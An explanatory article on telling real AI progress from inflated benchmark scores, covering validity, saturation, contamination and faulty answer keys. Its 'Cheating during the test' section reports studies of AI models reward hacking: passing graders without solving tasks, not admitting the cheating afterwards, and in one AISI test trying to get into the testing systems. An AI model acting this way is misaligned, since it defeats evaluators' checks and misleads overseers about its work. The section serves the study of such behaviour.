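# How to tell real AI progress from better benchmark scores: testing creativity, continual learning and long-term planning

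## What a benchmark score measures and what would count as progress

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. GSM8K, for example, is a collection of grade-school math word problems. A program checks each answer against the stored one and reports the percentage that match. Because every system gets the same tasks, anyone can repeat the test and rank the results, and benchmarks have become the field's main way of tracking progress. Their results have sometimes changed the field's direction, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes two cases. In 1987, a speech benchmark from DARPA, a US military research agency, showed that the best AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods, which helped cause a long slump in funding. In 2012, a neural network won by a wide margin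 on ImageNet, an image-classification benchmark, and set off the boom in deep learning.

AI models keep scoring higher on benchmarks. A higher score can mean that a system has become more capable, that its developers have prepared it better for that test, or that the measurement is flawed. To tell which, a reader needs to know what goes into a score.

### Frozen weights, harnesses and training

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, a very long calculation that turns input text into output text. The output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs the model on enormous amounts of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The developer then releases the model with its weights frozen, so nothing a user types changes them. Heise's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that Demis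 Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, says such models have a "goldfish brain": they can look something up on the web, but nothing from the session is stored in them.

A model whose weights are fixed can still adapt within a session. After seeing five examples of an invented spelling rule, it will often apply the rule to a sixth word. Using information in the current input to do better in this way is called in-context learning. The improvement is lost when the input is gone. Developers get around this by saving notes to a file and feeding them back in later, so whether "the model" learns can depend on whether the notes are counted as part of it.

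The software that keeps the notebook is part of the harness, which gives the model its tools, memory and budget during a test. Two laboratories can run the same model on the same questions and publish different scores because their harnesses differ. Published comparisons often ignore this. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which draws on a large collection of benchmark results, notes that results from outside sources were generally not produced with the same harness for different models. A three-point lead in such a comparison may therefore be due to the harness rather than the model.

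Developers also train models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scorer rates the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This takes many ratings. When a task is verifiable, meaning that a program can check the result quickly and automatically, as when it runs tests on code, ratings cost almost nothing and are mostly right. For a business plan, the developer has to pay human judges or use a second model in their place, and training then rewards whatever that judge rates highly, whether or not the plan is good. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on verifiable tasks. Those tasks also make convenient benchmark questions, so test scores can easily improve faster than general ability. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities,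 treats how far such training carries over to work that is harder to check as an open question.

### Construct validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. A written theory exam is a good test of whether someone knows the traffic rules, but it has low construct validity as a test of driving because people who cannot park can still pass it. Psychologists developed the idea for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality, and the same is largely true of "reasoning" in a language model.

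*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how carefully benchmark makers connect what they want to measure with what they claim. A search of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned benchmarks and language models. A small language model removed the plainly irrelevant ones, leaving 522, of which 29 expert reviewers accepted 445. For each benchmark, the reviewers answered questions about the phenomenon the makers want to capture, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim the makers draw from the results. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer.

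Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, covering terms such as "harmlessness" with no agreed meaning. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. 42.6% reused material from earlier benchmarks, and 12.3% took all their questions from a conveniently available dataset. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest can't tell whether a small lead is due to chance. Just 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark validly measured its subject.

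The choice of questions in a benchmark affects what its score means. AIME is a mathematics exam that students sit without a calculator, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle by hand. Bean and colleagues point out that a good score on a benchmark built from AIME questions would therefore not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. GSM8K questions require reading comprehension and arithmetic as well as reasoning, and the total score does not separate these skills. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of how well a model answers grade-school mathematics questions, but they are more doubtful when people treat the score as a measure of "logical reasoning".

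The percentages are approximate. When second reviewers reread 46 of the papers, agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review also leaves out papers published after 2024 and tests that companies publish without peer review. Some of the 46.6% that gave no justification may still measure exactly what they should, but readers cannot assume that somebody has checked whether a benchmark with "reasoning" in its name measures reasoning.

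### Saturation

Even a valid test can stop separating the best systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 text-only benchmarks for this problem, called saturation. It defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are close to the maximum and the differences between them lie within statistical noise. If the scores cluster well below the maximum, for example with five models at around 30%, the paper calls this stagnation, since a better method may still score higher.

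Their index works as follows. Take the best score, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅, and divide the gap by its standard error SE, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

S equals 1 when the top five scores are tied, and it falls toward 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Values of 0.7 and above count as high saturation.

Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error as if the test had only 100 questions, the square root of the actual number, so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is then about 4 percentage points. Dividing the 2-point gap by that error gives an R of about 0.49 and therefore an S of about 0.78, which counts as high saturation. If the fifth model had scored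 82%, S would have been about 0.01.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. That figure depends heavily on the formula's use of the square root of the test size. With all 10,000 questions in the formula, the standard error in the example shrinks to 0.4 points, the two-point gap becomes five times the standard error, and the benchmark no longer counts as saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full test size, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The index also takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so some of the 29 may be stagnant rather than saturated. These results support the claim that a great many of the benchmarks are saturated, but not a figure as precise as "nearly half".

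Age and size were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, though this simple trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated. Keeping the questions secret made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, too few to draw a conclusion. A good test can last about two years. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that specialists wrote and cross-checked at great expense, was released at the end of 2023, and Epoch AI dates its saturation to about two years later.

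A saturated benchmark may be good news if the test was valid and the models have mastered the task. In their slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) single out saturation on a test with known validity problems as the bad case, because it gives false confidence that a question about capability is settled. In either case, the benchmark cannot measure any further progress.

### What "the model got better" can mean

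Saying that a new model is better than an old one can mean that it does the benchmark's tasks better, that it does unfamiliar tasks better, or that it learns new skills with less experience.

Claims that a model has improved at a benchmark's tasks, can handle unfamiliar tasks, or learns faster each need different evidence. A higher score on a well-made benchmark alone supports only the first claim. To show that a model handles unfamiliar tasks, a tester needs tasks that neither the model nor its developers have seen, because developers can build their own knowledge of a task into the system. To show that a model learns faster, a tester needs a record of its practice as well as its results. If two systems both win 80% of their games at a new card game, one after 10 games and the other after 10,000, their final scores don't reveal that the first learned with far less practice.

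The distinctions draw on *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google. Chollet grades generalisation, which is success on tasks that differ from those a system was trained on, by how much the new situation differs from the old. Local generalisation covers new examples of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs. Broad generalisation covers a family of tasks, including situations the system's makers did not foresee. A robot that could make coffee in any kitchen would have it. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

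OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, shows that a system can be highly skilled without learning quickly or being able to do much beyond what it has practised. It beat top human players after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. But it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters, and once the public could play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to win within days.

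### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet thinks only the last of the claims, learning new skills from less experience, is about intelligence. He argues that chess impresses us because nobody is born knowing it, so a person who plays well must have learned to, using a general ability that would help with many other tasks. We can't infer the same of a machine that plays well, because its builders can program in their own knowledge of the game, as IBM did with Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, or train it on far more data.

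In a thought experiment, Chollet describes a table that stores game situations, each with a good move, and responds to any new situation with the move for the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, this table would master any video game, but its ability to generalise would stay fixed and tiny. Chollet concludes that skill at a task known in advance can never demonstrate intelligence. He argues that tests should instead measure skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how well a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into new skills over some range of tasks, with more credit for tasks further from that knowledge and experience. Such a test has to control for prior knowledge, experience and the difficulty of generalising to the new tasks. Chollet built the ARC puzzles, forerunners of today's ARC-AGI benchmarks, to do that.

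The argument against treating benchmark skill as intelligence seems sound, but the claim that intelligence is simply efficient learning is more doubtful. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, accepts learning efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the broad everyday notion reduces to it. Chollet also wants to hold experience constant, but a language model's experience is hard even to estimate, because it includes a large part of the public web and outsiders seldom know what else the developer added. He grants that plain skill is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. For example, a hospital that wants X-rays read accurately need not care how the system became accurate.

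His 2019 judgement that the deep-learning systems of the time were capable only of local generalisation is also now out of date as a description of AI. By August 2026, Epoch AI had reported that models had improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game on which they had probably not trained, and it called their reasoning "already quite flexible".

### Intelligence as a profile of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of ten broad abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score. The table gives the paper's results for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

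| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

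OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these scores don't describe its current ones. The total more than doubled in two years, but the score for storing new memories stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers conceal this gap with what they call capability contortions, mainly by feeding a model huge inputs, such as an entire codebase, so that its working memory substitutes for long-term memory. They consider this expensive and expect it to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

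Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting the abilities equally. When each ability adds to the total independently, a system can earn points for speed while retaining nothing between sessions, and Reynolds asks whether such a system should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a model could score 90% with no memory storage at all, and they advise publishing the whole profile alongside the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares rival definitions of AGI, reads the standard strictly, as requiring parity across the full profile, so a system with a jagged profile fails regardless of its total.

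Chollet's earlier paper raises the deeper objection that a test of generality should leave out reading, writing and similar abilities because they are products of past learning. It argues that a list of human abilities should inspire AI tests but not serve as a strict template. Leaving such abilities out would affect the totals, since general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics supply 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. There is reason to include them when measuring what a model can do now, but they are weaker evidence of how it will handle something new. A system that stores nothing it learns falls short whether or not they are included.

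### Why creativity, continual learning and long-term planning

Hassabis names continual learning, which means improving through a sequence of experiences and keeping what was learned, among the abilities AI still lacks. At Davos in January 2026, he also listed better long-term memory, reasoning and planning, and said that AGI would have to show the highest levels of human creativity, that of celebrated scientists and artists (Fortune, 2026). *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he has since shortened his forecast for AGI to two or three years but still proposes an "Einstein Test".

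This list is one laboratory head's judgement of what is missing and is not based on a theory of intelligence. Epoch AI identifies similar capabilities by asking which ones will determine AI's effect on the world. Its questions include whether AI can learn on the fly, come up with new ideas, and move from narrow tasks to messy, open-ended jobs. Learning on the fly directly affects safety because if a system can improve after release, tests before release cannot establish an upper limit on what it may be able to do.

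Most benchmarks are poorly designed to detect creativity, continual learning or long-term planning. Epoch AI says benchmarks have traditionally used text-only questions that are quick, easy to grade and still easier for human experts than for AI models.

Creativity means producing something both new and valuable, which is hard to test with an answer key because a key lists only answers that somebody already has. Exact matching, which 81.3% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used at least in part, would mark a brilliant unexpected answer wrong. Human test batteries avoid this problem by counting ideas. In one item from the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, test-takers list as many uses for a pencil as possible, which measures fluency but not whether any of the ideas is valuable.

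Continual learning can be measured only by comparing a model's performance before and after some experience. An ordinary benchmark doesn't make this comparison. Its questions are independent, their order doesn't matter, and the harness usually restarts the model for each one, which erases anything it learned from earlier questions. Hendrycks and colleagues do include items that test learning over time, such as recalling the topic of yesterday's conversation, but these require the tester to have had that conversation with the model the day before.

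Feedback on long-term plans comes late. A café owner who signs a bad lease in March may not feel the effects until November, and by then dozens of later decisions make it hard to tell which one caused the trouble. Planning carries just 1% of the weight in the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, and the sample item asks for a 14-day trip to three European cities, given the direct flights and a friend to meet in Bucharest. GPT-5 earned full marks for planning, but this puzzle states every constraint at the outset, and a grader can check the itinerary in a minute.

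## Checking a score for leaked answers, faulty questions and cheating

A reader needs to know whether a score is sound before asking what ability it reflects. A score can be too high because the model saw the answers in training, it cheated during the test, or the developer tried many versions and published the best one. Faulty questions can make a score too high or too low. The publisher usually has the data to rule out these problems, so that data is worth requesting.

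### Fresh questions

Contamination means that a model's training data includes test questions or answers. It usually happens without bad intent, because developers train on a large part of the public web, where people post popular benchmarks, discuss them and share solutions. Deleting exact copies from the training data helps but misses paraphrases and translations.

The most direct check is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and see whether the score drops. In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI did this for GSM8K, the grade-school math benchmark. They wrote about 1,200 new problems, called the set GSM1k, and checked that people found them about as hard as the originals. Of the models tested, all now long out of date, some scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time barely dropped.

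A reader can ask whether anyone has run both the new model and the old one on unpublished questions, how many there were, and how each model did. Suppose the old model scores 80% on a public test and 79% on 500 unpublished questions, while the new model scores 90% and 82%. The company reports a gain of 10 points, but the gain on the unpublished questions is 3. Harder questions can't easily explain the new model's eight-point drop, because they would have lowered the old model's score too, and it fell by only one point. The new model has probably seen some of the public questions, or its developers have trained it on very similar ones.

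Even the remaining 3 points may be chance. The 500 questions are a sample of all the questions the testers could have written, and another 500 would have given slightly different scores. Statisticians call this sampling error. For a score p on n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), which comes to 1.8 points for the old model and 1.7 for the new one. If each model answered its own independent set of 500, the standard error of the gap between them is

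√(0.79 × 0.21/500 + 0.82 × 0.18/500) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 points. Two equally good models would end up 3 or more points apart in nearly one such comparison in four. A common rule of thumb asks for a gap of two standard errors, and for a 3-point gap that would take about 1,400 questions per model.

It takes less work to give both models the same questions. An easy or hard batch then affects both alike, and only the questions that one model solves and the other misses affect the measured gain. Suppose the new model solves 30 questions that the old one missed and misses 15 that the old one solved. The gain is still 3 points, but the standard error falls to about 1.3 points, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. If the counts were 60 and 45, the standard error would be 2.0 points and chance would again be a plausible explanation. A publisher who wants to prove a small gain should therefore release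 the results for each question.

### Dates and memory

Writing hundreds of good questions costs money, but testers can check for leaked answers without doing so if a test's existing tasks are dated. They can compare a model's score on tasks published before its training cutoff, the date its training data ends, with its score on later ones. If a model solves 70% of the programming-contest problems from each month up to June, when its data ends, and 45% from July onwards, it has probably seen the earlier problems. A slow decline is harder to interpret, since contest setters may simply have made later problems harder. Testing a second model with a different cutoff helps, because a drop at that model's own cutoff would show that difficulty is not the cause.

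The comparison depends on knowing the model's training cutoff. Developers don't always publish it, and they may use newer data in the last stages of training. A task with a recent date can also be a reworded version of an old problem.

Testers can also give a model part of a test item and ask it to supply the rest from memory. A model that recites the exact wording of a question, or a solution with the original programmer's comments, has almost certainly seen it before. Failure to recite is much weaker evidence that the model hasn't seen the item, because a model, like a person who has read last year's exam, may benefit from having seen the questions without being able to quote them.

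### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

After its release in August 2024, SWE-bench Verified became the standard test of AI programming. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the repair, and has to write the repair. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and nothing else has broken. To build the set, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and kept those that seemed sound.

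In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

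They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that the task never mentioned. One task could be passed only by code containing a function with a particular name, though a repair without it would have worked just as well. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task hadn't asked for. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the task described only one of them but the tests covered all three. Another 5.1% had assorted other faults.

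The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the tasks OpenAI checked, which it picked from those a model had struggled with. That is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could pass those honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, only 3 points above the record. Any faults among the other 362 tasks would lower that maximum further.

Yet GPT-5.2, another OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a setting that the task description didn't specify, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned roughly which later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then looked for memorised answers more widely. It gave GPT-5 each task with its official solution and had it try different prompts on GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns. Another model judged how much task-specific detail the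 three models produced, and for the strongest cases a further model checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed the answer. All three reproduced details of some tasks. The Gemini model produced parts of a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers. It's less clear how many points this added, because OpenAI didn't estimate what the models would have scored without memory. The 31 near-impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the test, about as much as the best score had risen in those six months, so memory could produce a gain of that size. OpenAI concluded that higher scores on this test no longer show meaningful improvement in real programming. That seems a reasonable working rule, though the models may still have been improving at programming.

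### Wrong answer keys and the ceiling they impose

A multiple-choice test has the same problem when its answer key is wrong. MMLU, once the most cited benchmark for language models, covers subjects from history to genetics. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), around 6.5% of its questions are faulty, so a model that knew every right answer would score about 93%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. GPT-4.1 could therefore gain only about 3 more points by knowing every right answer, although its score is almost 10 points below 100%.

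A model could score a point or two above the ceiling, because some questions are ambiguous rather than wrong, and a guess among four options matches even a bad key a quarter of the time. To score 98%, though, it would have to reproduce most of the key's mistakes. Having seen the key would help it do that, while knowing the subject would not.

It helps to ask a benchmark's publisher who checked the answer key, what share of items they found faulty, and how the models rank without those items. The clearest warning is a score higher than the share of sound questions, which happened on SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI had recommended this test in February as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, partly because OpenAI had found much less contamination in it. The best models' scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

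OpenAI then audited this test too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the company's recommendation of it. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspect tasks. After AI agents examined these in detail, a researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review of the same 286 tasks, with five engineers per task, 249 were judged broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated the overall share at about 30%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space where the hidden test requires two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

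Some of the faults can raise scores. The engineers found that in 9.4% of the tasks the main problem was tests that checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass. (Code can also pass thorough tests and still be something no maintainer would accept.) About another 25% of the tasks have faults that should make honest work fail, so an honest model should score at most around 75%. The best models had already scored higher. They may have guessed unstated requirements from the style of the surrounding code, which is a real but minor skill, or they may have remembered or copied the answers.

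The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its coding index in June 2026, because some models had copied the solution from the project's own history. With the new test, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which scored 73. The same OpenAI agent had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. When one result differs that much from the rest, there is good reason to inspect the test before drawing conclusions about the model.

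### Cheating during the test

Reward hacking is when a system gets a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task. Fresh questions don't prevent it, because the cheating happens during the test. An agent that can run programs and search the web has many more chances to cheat than a model that only answers multiple-choice questions.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI systems, distinguishes two forms of cheating. An agent may find the answer somewhere it was not supposed to look, or it may pass the automatic grader without solving the problem. When CAISI searched its old test logs in late 2025, it found many attempts but relatively few successes. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini attempted 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and passed five of them with code that didn't properly fix the problem, which raised its score by one percentage point.

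Half a year later, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which Sol cheated.

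| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

None of the three rules for scoring cheating runs is satisfactory. Counting a cheating run as a failure may be unfair to a model that could have done the task honestly. Leaving such runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, and produced a horizon more than 20 times as long as counting them as failures. METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement.

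*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the work METR does to find cheating. METR runs each task six times. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to score them. Including restarts and repairs, a full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models don't reliably say whether they cheated. For *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI had a language model read the records of cybersecurity tests and mark any action that broke the rules. Every model AISI examined had tried to cheat in some runs. When AISI asked about it, the models didn't consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.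 The monitoring model can miss cases, so AISI treats its counts as minimums. Staff also read transcripts by hand before AISI publishes capability results.

According to a Chinese news report on the study, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%. These figures count attempts, most of which may not have affected a score. AISI saw no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, and it suspects that training methods matter more.

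A faulty task can also lead a model to cheat. One of AISI's tests was impossible to solve because of a configuration error. The model kept looking for a way around the problem and tried to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert.

Until recently there was little public data for comparing how often models cheat. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and the tracker now includes a reward-hacking benchmark covering 20 models. Gray Swan measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats and averages it over 25 scenarios. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The models range from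 almost never cheating to cheating most of the time.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Sol's. But the gap between 4% and 60% is far too large for the true rates to be close. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

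The tracker's rates help show which scores to be suspicious of, but they can't tell readers how much to subtract from other scores. A model that cheats in half of Gray Swan's runs has not necessarily faked half its points on a coding benchmark, where the opportunities are different and many attempts to cheat fail. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of instructions influence how often a model cheats. For a model near the bottom of the table, a high agent score means little until someone has read the transcripts. For any model, the publisher should be able to say what share of runs it flagged, how it scored them, and what the result would be under a different scoring rule.

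### Many versions, one published score

A score can pass all these checks and still mislead if the publisher picked it from many. Suppose a developer submits 27 identical copies of a model to a test and publishes the highest score. The copies' scores differ only by luck, so the highest will on average be too high. If each score has a standard error of 11 points, the best of 27 will average about 22 points above the true value.

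Something like this became a public dispute in 2025. Chatbot Arena, run by an organisation called LMArena, is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, R, such that the chance of model A beating model B is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes, and a lead of 17 points about 52%.

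*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million of these contests and found that some companies had been testing many unreleased versions on the site without having to publish the results. Meta had 27 private versions there in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. To see how much scores could differ by luck alone, the researchers entered one model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model that had seemed about equally good in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

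The site's organisers rejected much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, pointing out that the error ranges of the two identical copies overlap. They do overlap, since each range extends about 20 points either way, and the gap of 17 is only slightly more than one standard error. But the objection still stands, because it doesn't depend on one copy being better. A company free to publish only the higher score, 1069, would have gained from the noise, and readers would have had no way of knowing.

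LMArena has the better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the advantage and give two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20. LMArena objects that the original simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores, which determined the result. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says that even this disappears as new visitors vote on the released model.

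Fresh votes remove luck, but not the advantage of a version that suits the people who vote on the site. If visitors like long, cheerful answers, a company that tests 27 styles will find the one they like best, and its lead will last however many votes come in. LMArena regards this as helping companies find their best models. But a reader can't tell from the rating whether a model gained by becoming more capable or by matching voters' tastes.

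The sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at Cohere, a competitor with models on the site, argue that only some companies knew they could test many versions privately. LMArena replies that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could do it. It promised to state this more explicitly. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 versions at once, it would label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that LMArena's first reply didn't address the unpublished scores. A provisional label doesn't disclose those scores, which would also have let the public see how well the companies' other attempts had turned out.

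Companies can also be selective about the resources they give each model. If a model solves each task in 60% of attempts, and the tester counts any success in three independent attempts, its score becomes 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. A rival that gets one attempt and scores 65% is the better model but looks far worse. More computing time, better tools or a more elaborate harness can have a similar effect, as on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) followed good practice in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It documented its harness and hardware, and it first checked its set-up by reproducing the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

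So a reader should ask how many versions the developer tested, whether every model had the same number of attempts and the same budget, and which results the developer left out. It also helps to compare the benchmarks in the announcement with those reported for the previous model. If one was dropped without explanation, the new model may have done badly on it, though OpenAI's treatment of SWE-bench Verified shows that there can be good reasons to drop a benchmark.

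It also matters who could have stopped publication. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol because the evaluation used confidential information. METR says their review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information, and METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

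## Testing whether a skill carries over to unfamiliar tasks

A sound score shows that a system can do the tasks in the test. To find out whether it can also do tasks it hasn't practised, testers either alter familiar tasks and see whether the score drops, or build tasks unlike anything in the training data. Altering tasks takes little work and reveals when a system has memorised answers. Building new ones takes much more work, but gives a better indication of whether AI has become more capable.

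### Altering familiar tasks

Suppose a math problem has a baker fill 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sell 5 rolls, which leaves 19. A tester can change the numbers, replace the rolls with marbles, or add that 3 of the rolls have seeds. A pupil who understands the problem can solve every version. If a model solves the original but subtracts the 3 seeded rolls when they are mentioned, it has probably matched the problem to a familiar pattern without working out which facts matter.

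In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple made such a test, GSM-Symbolic, from 100 problems in the grade-school benchmark GSM8K. As *LPDS* (2026) explains, they turned each problem into a template that keeps the solution steps the same while a program changes the names, numbers and other details. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reports that adding a single clause cut accuracy by up to 65%, and that in another study from the same year, changing the order of the facts cut it by over 30%.

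Newer models cope better. In October 2025, *MathRobust-LV* still found a drop on GSM-Symbolic for every model it tested. In August 2026, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* applied seven kinds of change to the same 100 problems, each in steps from mild to severe. The stronger models handled most changes of format and wording well, but they did much worse on questions they should have declined to answer, especially those with an impossible premise, such as a baker who sells 30 of 24 rolls.

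A score can also drop because the change made the task harder, even if the model hadn't memorised the original. Two versions of GSM-Symbolic add one or two steps to the solution, and people would make more mistakes on those too. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) avoids making the mathematics harder by changing only how the problem appears on the page. *GSM-SEM* (2026) rewrites problems but keeps the final answer the same, so testers can produce new variants for every run without paying anyone to work out new answers.

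To judge progress, it helps to compare how much an old and a new model's scores drop between the original problems and the variants. If the old model falls from 90% to 70% and the new one from 95% to 93%, the gain is 5 points on the original problems and 23 on the variants. The new model is much less dependent on the exact wording. But all the variants are school mathematics, so the result is evidence of what Chollet calls local generalisation, but little evidence of how the model would handle a task with rules it has never seen.

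### The ARC-AGI puzzles

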